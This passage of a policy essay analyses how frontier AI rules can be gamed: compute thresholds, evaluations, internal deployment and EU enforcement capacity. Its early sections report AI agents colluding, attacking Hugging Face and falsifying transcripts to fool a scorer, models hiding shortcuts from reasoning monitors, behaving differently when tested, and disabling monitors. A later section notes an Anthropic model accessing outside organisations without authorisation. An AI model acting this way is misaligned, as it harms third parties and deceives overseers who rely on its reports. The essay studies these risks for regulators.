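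OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of their behaviour. Developers now check for this awareness. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chemical and biological tests. Awareness can also make a model behave worse. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when its reasoning described the situation as contrived, apparently because it treated the test as a puzzle or as a simulation without consequences. A regulator therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a standard safety margin to every score, because nobody knows in advance whether awareness will make the results look better or worse.

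In July 2026 models went much further than recognising a test. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that act on their own using software tools. Each had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without the break-in, but wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had got it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not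 to steal answers.

Some agents also falsified records of their actions, which METR found in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The trials were small, and when agents gave a reason for tampering, they said they were trying to fool the scorer rather than a person. But METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful falsification, which matters because an auditor would ask to see transcripts.

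Nobody at OpenAI was trying to cheat here. Laws against selective testing are designed for a developer that knows what its model can do and might hide it. An auditor with full access to the company's records can expose that, but is in a weaker position if the model's behavior has misled the developer too.

Google's case shows how a well-meant penalty can make this worse. In a small training run that didn't contribute to any product, Google's training process penalised shortcuts that the model mentioned in its written reasoning. According to Google's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of actual shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Wording associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. If the number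 of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

Legislators should avoid creating the same pressure. If a law fined developers whenever a model's reasoning mentioned cheating, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model not to mention it. That would weaken one of the better ways to catch cheating, which is to read the model's reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. The monitoring systems companies used caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality, and models could disable or fool some of them.

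### Moving from public release to internal use

A developer can avoid a rule that applies at release by delaying the release or never releasing the model. It may have other reasons to wait, as OpenAI did when it held GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, when no frontier AI law applied to it. But each duty that begins at release makes waiting slightly more attractive.

Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from asking it for help with a pathogen, but it adds other risks. The developer may let the model write the company's code, run experiments on its computers and help train the next model, and fewer outsiders can notice if something goes wrong. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July attack was an internal research prototype that the company didn't plan to release.

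American legislators have addressed internal use fairly directly. California's law requires frameworks and regular risk summaries to cover it, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could restrict it. EU law is much less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model "on the market", and the definition of such models excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap, left by legislators who had a finished, static model in mind.

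Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the duties don't apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it purely internally, the model isn't essential for providing a product or service to others, and it doesn't affect people's rights. On this basis, *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes that the Act generally doesn't cover internal use.

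Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, thinks it covers a good deal. The argument turns on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with other software. The steps are these:

1. The Act applies to an AI system once a company puts it into service, and this includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU.
2. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service.
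3. A model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work inside a company, so the developer will normally have built it into a system.

Pistillo accepts exceptions for research and testing before a system goes into use, and for models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, which Pistillo distinguishes from research aimed at products. Pistillo's argument fits the Act's purpose better, since it would be odd to regulate a weak model that a company sells and ignore a stronger one that runs its laboratory. But the argument depends on reading a recital generously, and Pistillo calls the question open.

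The July attack is a difficult case even on Pistillo's reading, because the prototype was being tested, and testing before use is one of the exceptions. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A provider's duties could depend heavily on which models take part, because they are much clearer for a model it has put on the market than for a prototype. METR found that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was in the same evaluation as the prototype.

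The European Commission's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August, is testing how far the Act reaches. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the requests concern the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and that the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The EU could settle the matter by amending the Act to cover any model above the compute threshold from the start of training, whether or not the developer means to sell it.

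That amendment would use a strength of compute thresholds. A developer that keeps a model from customers has no users or revenue to count, but it still has to use chips to train the model.

### Which kind of gaming is worse

| Way around the rule | What could reveal it | What remains if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Understating a compute total | Chip purchases, cloud records, electricity use | A frontier model without the extra duties |
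| Building a capable model below the threshold | Tests of the finished model | A model usually somewhat behind the frontier, without the extra duties |
| Reporting only favourable tests | Full logs, or an outsider repeating the test | A model in too low a tier |
| Training towards the test | New, secret questions | A model in too low a tier, or with weak safeguards |
| A model that behaves differently under test | Its written reasoning, or records of real use | Possibly the most capable model of all, wrongly cleared |

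Gaming a compute rule is generally easier to detect than gaming an evaluation. A false compute total conflicts with other companies' records, at least when the developer rents its chips. A developer that actually stays below the threshold leaves no false record, but anyone with access to the model can test what it does. Evaluation gaming ranges from fairly easy to nearly impossible to detect. An auditor can find missing test runs, but a model that behaves well only when tested gets the same result as a safe model.

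Gaming an evaluation probably also leaves more risk than gaming a compute threshold. A developer that gets more capability from less compute could usually have built a stronger model with more, so the models that stay under the threshold tend not to be the most capable ones. A mistaken evaluation can clear even the most capable model, and the developer may then give that model more access because of the good result. The exception is a compute threshold set so high, or left unchanged for so long, that very dangerous models fall below it.

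The banking example suggests using two measures that fail in different ways, so that each limits how far a firm can exploit the other. In the first worked example, the bank could swap bonds for loans under the leverage ratio without adding capital, but only until its loans reached 75. At that point the risk-weighted rule also required capital of 3 (75 × 0.5 × 8%), and any further loans would have needed more.

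The AI equivalent is the either-or rule described earlier, based on compute and test results. A dangerous model escapes it only if both measures miss it:

**Chance that both miss = chance that the threshold misses × chance that the tests miss, given that the threshold has missed**

A second measure helps most when it catches the models that the first one misses. Suppose the threshold misses 20% of dangerous models and the tests miss 10%. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, only 2% of dangerous models get past both. But the mistakes may well be related, because a small developer below the threshold may also run poor tests. If the tests miss half of the dangerous models below the threshold and none above it, they still miss 10% overall, but the threshold misses all of those models too, so it adds nothing to the tests.

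It doesn't help at all if a good test score can cancel the duties that the threshold imposed, as EU law sometimes allows.

It also matters who holds the evidence. In July the agents could alter parts of the transcripts, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, whose records OpenAI didn't control. If a regulator gets its compute figures, test results and incident reports from the same developer, a single monitoring failure could corrupt all three. Chip-use records from a cloud company, or tests that a government body runs on its own computers, would be a better second check even if they measured the danger less precisely.

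## How quickly each kind of rule goes out of date

A compute threshold goes out of date even if nobody tries to avoid it. Budgets grow and chips get cheaper, so more models cross a fixed threshold every year. Developers also learn to train more efficiently, so models below the threshold gain abilities that used to take more compute. The threshold can therefore cover many models that are no longer unusual and miss some that have become dangerous.

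### More models above the threshold

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first above the American threshold of 10^26. From the trend at that time, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures include only models notable enough for its database. A model just above an old threshold is less likely to be notable, so the true totals will probably be higher.

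*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. If the EU raised its threshold tenfold, it would still have nearly half as many models to deal with. (The number of companies will grow more slowly, since a large developer may release several models a year.)

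Most of this growth comes from larger training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled about every year.

### Dangerous abilities below the threshold

Training efficiency is the amount of performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If it improves at a steady rate, the compute needed for a particular ability falls like this:

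**Compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ (yearly improvement)^t**

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Longterm Wiki attributes a similar estimate to Epoch AI, that efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months.

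Suppose that an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed falls threefold a year. In about 2.1 years it will take 10^25 FLOP. If a law requires a review of its threshold every two years and changes take effect 180 days after the review, the old number can stay in force for two and a half years. By then the ability will take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of the original amount.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall tenfold | Total fall over 2.5 years |
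|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | About 6-fold |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | About 16-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 32-fold |
| 10-fold | 1 year | About 320-fold |

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, set by President Biden's executive order of October 2023, is already out of date by this measure. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP then would take about 3 × 10^24 now, which is below even the EU's threshold. So if the American threshold was right in 2023, it is about thirty times too high now. Officials had not tied it to any known danger, because nobody had trained a model that large at the time.

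Small developers may benefit less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from a design change that saves far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If that continues, the compute needed for an ability could fall from 10^27 to 10^26 operations quite quickly but take much longer to reach the 10^23 that small developers can afford.

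In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That price can fall because chips get cheaper or companies cut their margins, as well as because models become more efficient, so the estimate doesn't measure training efficiency. Someone who confused the two would expect an ability to need about 600 times less training compute after two and a half years, instead of the 16 times less implied by the threefold annual rate.

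### The acceleration of 2026

Recent data suggest that training may be improving faster than it used to. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before later training stages such as reinforcement learning, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

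Training efficiency isn't necessarily improving seven times as fast, because a developer can lower its loss with better algorithms or simply with more compute, and the published figures don't separate the two. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the jump came when it did because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the jump would be a one-off.

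Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a METR note of 5 December, which offers the hypothesis that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

This evidence doesn't justify writing the faster rate into law, but legislators can't assume that the old rate will hold for a whole review period either. If the compute needed began to fall tenfold a year, a threshold that was right at one review would be more than 300 times too high by the time the next change took effect.

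### Why one number can't correct both errors

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the leading models use 10^27. Each year after that, the compute used by leading models quadruples, while the compute needed for the ability falls by two-thirds.

| Years from now | Compute needed for the ability | Compute of the leading models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10 |
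| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^27 | 120 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^28 | About 17,000 |

Today a threshold of 10^26 covers every model likely to have the ability, and only models within a factor of ten of the leaders. Two years from now no threshold can do both. Legislators would have to lower the number to 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering every model likely to have the ability, but raise it to 1.6 × 10^27, about 144 times the lower figure, to keep covering only models near the frontier. Lowering it would cover more models far behind the leaders, while raising it would miss more models likely to have the ability.

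### Who can change the number, and in which direction

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can raise or lower the Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. They have three months to object and can extend this to six. The Act mentions two developments that might justify a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms tend to be a reason to lower the threshold, because a given ability then takes less compute, while more efficient hardware tends to be a reason to raise it, because ordinary developers can then afford more compute.

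The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026, nearly two years after the Act came into force. Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for updating it, and cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. Raising it would exempt some ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones. The Commission can partly correct for this by designating capable models below the threshold, and it can also release harmless models above it. But it has to do this one model at a time, and it must notice a small model before it can designate it.

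Under the FRONTIER Act, thresholds can only be raised. Raising them can exclude the growing number of ordinary models above the line, but if a new training method let developers build a dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. A reasonable argument for this restriction is that it stops an agency from steadily extending its reach over smaller companies. However, it relies on the compute needed for a dangerous model going up, and so far the compute needed for any given ability has gone down.

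California's legislators considered giving officials more freedom to change definitions but decided against it. The California Legislature's text of SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust definitions, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this power among those removed to meet opponents' concerns. The remaining mechanism is a yearly review by the California Department of Technology, which took public comments until 1 June 2026 and can only recommend changes to the legislature. If the department recommends a new number in January 2027 and legislators pass it that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. The compute needed for a given ability could fall by a factor of three in that year.

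| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | Can they exclude models that have become ordinary? | Can they add dangerous models that need less compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Yes, by raising the number or releasing a model | Yes, by lowering the number or designating a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Officials, but only upwards | Yes | Only through a new Act of Congress |
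| California SB 53 | The legislature, with the department's advice | Only through a new state law | Only through a new state law |

When a threshold triggers testing, the power to lower it matters more than the power to raise it, because failing to test a dangerous model does far more harm than testing a harmless one.

### Anthropic's 10^25 and David Sacks's objection

The two errors also underlie a dispute over the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to 24/7 Wall St., he thought some of the ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) notes that leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP,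 a hundred times the threshold.

Sacks is right about the trend if compute is the only test. The chips for a 10^25 FLOP run now cost only a few million dollars to rent, so plenty of start-ups could cross that line. But if training efficiency triples each year, 10^25 FLOP can now produce a model roughly as capable as 10^26 could in the summer of 2024, when California's legislators passed SB 1047 with a threshold of 10^26. Someone who thought that threshold was right then should find 10^25 about right today, so its distance from the leading models doesn't show that it is too low. Sacks wants the threshold to stay near the frontier, whereas Anthropic's number is closer to one that stays at a fixed level of ability.

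Whether the bill would cover small start-ups depends on whether it has a test besides compute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in Anthropic's June policy framework. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a $4 million training run and $20 million in sales would not meet this second test, however many FLOP it used. Sacks's objection is a good one if the bill uses 10^25 FLOP alone, but if the bill also applies the second test as the framework does, most of Silicon Valley is exempt from the duties and his objection mainly concerns which models are called "frontier".

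The framework addresses the risk of going out of date more openly than most of the laws do. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, and wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. The revenue figure would also rise with inflation. But even if the compute figure were lowered, the second test would still exempt a small developer with a dangerous model.

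### How tests wear out

Detailed rules avoid the compute problem because they measure ability directly, but the tests soon go out of date. Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, in January 2025. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The exam's makers have since produced a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on it by October.

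Tests of dangerous abilities have gone out of date even faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds mock company networks and checks whether models can break into them. In April 2026 a model beat its small, weakly defended network for the first time. In December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. That network was hardened and had no deliberate way in, although nobody was actively defending it and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. If an agency had written the April network into a regulation, that test would have been almost useless for assessing the best models by the end of the year.

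A test that every leading model passes can still determine which models a legal duty covers. If the test is breaking into a hardened network, the duty covers any model that can do it, whether its developer used 10^27 FLOP or 10^24. A compute threshold, by contrast, can miss a model that better algorithms have made just as capable with less compute. But once every leading model passes, the regulator can't use the test to tell how much more dangerous the next model is, and needs a harder test and a higher tier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty at METR, where abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

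An old test is a bigger problem when it starts to give misleadingly reassuring results. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a study of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A better score on an old alignment test may therefore mean only that the model is better at recognizing when it is being tested.

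### Late standards and moving deadlines

Tests usually reach companies through technical standards, which can be slow to arrive, as the EU's experience shows. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depended on the standards. The new deadlines would be December 2027 at the latest for most systems, instead of August 2026, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products such as machinery, instead of August 2027. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports that the EU extended the high-risk deadline in May 2026.

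These delays didn't affect the duties for the most advanced models, which rely on the Code of Practice. The Code was also late, but only by about two months. Its drafters could work faster partly because they described procedures and let developers choose the tests, which left less technical detail to agree on. This should also help the Code last, because a requirement to use state-of-the-art evaluations doesn't need rewriting whenever an old test becomes too easy, although officials have to keep learning what the state of the art is.

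Publish-and-follow laws go out of date even more slowly, since developers can revise their own frameworks as soon as a test stops being useful. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the choice behind California's SB 53 as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. The law was meant to produce evidence for later rules while leaving the details to developers.

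California may now take on more of those details. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. There are good reasons for both, since the present law requires so little. But the state would then have to keep the standards up to date, and it currently has to pass a new law each time it updates a single number.

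### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Legislators could avoid repeated amendments by indexing the threshold so that it moves automatically. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a rule like this would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while a fixed threshold would cover more new models each year. The leverage ratio also adjusts automatically, because a bank's required capital grows with its exposures without anyone revising the 3%.

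A threshold indexed to the largest training run requires a reliable compute figure for that run, which developers often keep secret. A company might also learn that it was covered, or no longer covered, only when a rival published its results. A regulator could solve most of this by collecting compute figures in confidence and announcing one number each January for the year ahead.

The more serious drawback of indexing is that it corrects only for the growing number of ordinary models above the threshold, and it lets new abilities escape coverage sooner. Suppose an ability first appears in the largest model, when the threshold is a tenth of that model's compute. If the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year, it drops below a fixed threshold after about 2.1 years. If the threshold also rises fourfold a year with the frontier, the gap shrinks twelvefold a year and closes after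 only about 11 months. Regulators would have less than half as long to prepare for uncovered models with that ability.

How much an outdated threshold matters depends on the danger. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better efficiency helps large developers as well as small ones, so the largest will tend to discover new abilities first. This supports using an indexed threshold, which rises with the largest models, to find dangers nobody has seen before. Some dangers may also fade as models improve. Once defenders have used stronger models to repair their software, last year's hacking model can do less damage. But a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen doesn't become harmless because a larger model exists.

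Legislators could instead index the threshold to the compute needed for a given ability, so that it fell over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues' expert panel would do something like this for their proposed cap. But nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for an ability falls. The range that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give implies a drop of between about 4-fold and 64-fold in two and a half years. An automatic formula could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so regulators would do better to adjust the threshold when they see what smaller models can do.

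Rules could also use pretraining loss instead of compute, since loss improves with better algorithms as well as with more compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and promise not to pass each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

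Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains on Anthropic's behalf that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at coding and science. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A limit on loss would have treated them as equals. Such a limit would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Developers would all have to measure loss on the same secret text, since OpenAI's figures come from its own code.

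No single measure stays accurate for both unknown and known dangers, so it makes sense to treat them separately. An indexed compute threshold suits the heavier duties to search for unknown dangers, which are most likely to appear first in the largest models. For known dangers, such as help with pathogens, the duty should depend on a fixed level of ability, and a low compute threshold could determine which developers have to test for it. Regulators would need the power to lower that threshold as training becomes more efficient, a power the FRONTIER Act withholds.

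## How much supervision regulators can carry out

New tests and up-to-date thresholds have little effect unless somebody enforces them. If a law requires a developer to evaluate its model and no official has time to check the result, the developer is in effect certifying itself. A few officials can check a simple number such as training compute, but they learn very little from it about what is going wrong. They could not have learned from OpenAI's compute totals that its agents were about to attack Hugging Face. The amount of detail a law can usefully contain therefore depends partly on how many competent people will enforce it.

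### The EU's powers and staff

The EU has some of the strongest powers over frontier developers anywhere. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office exercises them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets them out in order of severity:

1. The Office can demand documents and information, such as a provider's reports on its models.
2. If these aren't enough, or if the Office's panel of scientific experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The provider must give access, including to source code if the Office asks for it.
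3. The Office can order the provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and in an extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider may offer commitments first, and the Commission can make these binding and close the case.

Breaches carry the Act's usual maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for refusing to hand over documents or give access, though Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million. A lower fine for withholding evidence would make it worthwhile to hide a serious breach. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

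Few people are available to use these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit in late July. That unit and a second one, which handles regulation and compliance, had 71 people together, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 2026).

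That would bring the total to about 110. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, had argued that these two units needed at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Office also enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and for those built into the largest online platforms (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts gives it some outside help, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Most of the experts work in academia, so they can advise on a difficult case but probably can't spend months testing models.

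### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that, according to Virkkunen, the requests covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

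In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' attacks on other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Four months after the Hugging Face attack, the regulator was still relying on the developers to tell it how many incidents had taken place.

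All the enforcement steps reported by early December were requests for information. The first cases under the Digital Services Act also produced no fines within a year, so this pace isn't unusually slow for the Commission. But Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement, and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

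In November three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, objected in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

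The Commission has answered mainly by pointing to what it has done. Virkkunen said in October that the Office "has started enforcing these rules" and had asked developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of, as Constantin reports. That month the Commission also called a special meeting of its expert panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Together with the new posts, these steps are a reasonable start, but they don't meet the letter's main objection. A request for information produces another statement from the developer, which somebody still has to verify.

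Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that the Office depends on developers' judgments as well as the facts they supply. A developer decides what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, under which providers would have to disclose them but could still choose freely. This would take few resources and help a small team decide where to look first, but it would not show whether a developer had reported its results honestly.

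### Britain, the United States and California

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more testers than the EU has, but no power to compel a developer to cooperate. The institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement with their developers. Congress allowed the center up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each and leave nothing for computing.

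California collects reports but doesn't test models. Under SB 53, developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose main work is responding to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Only the Attorney General can seek fines. The office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027, but the law gives it no power to inspect a model when a report looks incomplete.

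| Body | Staff | Budget | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including about 40 on AI safety (mid-2026) | €46.5 million (figure reported in 2025) | Documents, access to models, orders and fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, including about 90 technical (August 2025) | £100 million at its launch in 2023 | None: developers cooperate voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Enough money for about 40 | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2026) | None: developers cooperate voluntarily |
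| California's emergency office and Attorney General | No separate testing body | No separate testing budget | Receive reports and seek fines |

(The budgets cover different periods and activities, so they give only a rough idea of scale.)

Voluntary testing can still be thorough, as the British institute showed when it tested OpenAI's models on its hardest network. But a developer can withdraw cooperation when it expects a bad result, which is when a regulator most needs access. The EU could benefit from British expertise, and the EU and Britain both belong to an international network that develops shared evaluation methods. Sharing the results for a particular model would be harder, because they often contain company secrets or details that would help an attacker.

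### How bank supervision grew

Banking shows that detailed rules can lead to more regulators and more reporting. Haldane and Madouros calculated that Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980, and one for every 300 in 2011. The United States had one regulator for every three banks in 1935, and three for every bank in 2011. The quarterly form that the Federal Reserve required of bank holding companies filled 547 spreadsheet columns in 1986 and 2,271 in 2011.

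This extra work didn't prevent the financial crisis. Haldane and Madouros thought complicated rules had drawn supervisors into checking compliance line by line, and they wanted fewer but more experienced supervisors. AI regulators could repeat this mistake by requiring hundreds of pages of documents that nobody has time to read.

If 15 companies sold models with systemic risk in the EU, the AI safety unit would have just under three people for each, about the same as the average for American banks. But the average American bank is a small lender whose products examiners have known for decades. A frontier developer is more comparable to the largest banks, which have whole teams of examiners working inside them.

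### A rough estimate of the work

The number of evaluators a regulator needs depends on how many models it covers and how thoroughly it checks each one:

**Evaluators needed = models a year × risk areas × staff-weeks per risk area ÷ working weeks a year**

The earlier model counts and forecasts imply roughly 20 to 80 new models a year above the EU's threshold, so 40 is a reasonable middle figure. The EU's Code of Practice always requires developers to assess four risk areas. An evaluator might have 44 working weeks a year after holidays and training. The number of staff-weeks needed to check each risk area is a guess, and it depends heavily on how thorough the check is.

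| What officials do | Staff-weeks per risk area | Staff-weeks for 40 models | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and question the developer's evidence | 1 | 160 | 4 |
| Repeat the most important tests | 6 | 960 | 22 |
| Run a full evaluation of their own | 20 | 3,200 | 73 |

Suppose half of the AI safety unit's 40 people can work on evaluations, while the others handle incidents, legal questions and management. Those 20 evaluators have 880 staff-weeks a year. They could easily read every developer's evidence, and they could repeat most of the important tests. If they ran only full evaluations, they could cover 11 models a year.

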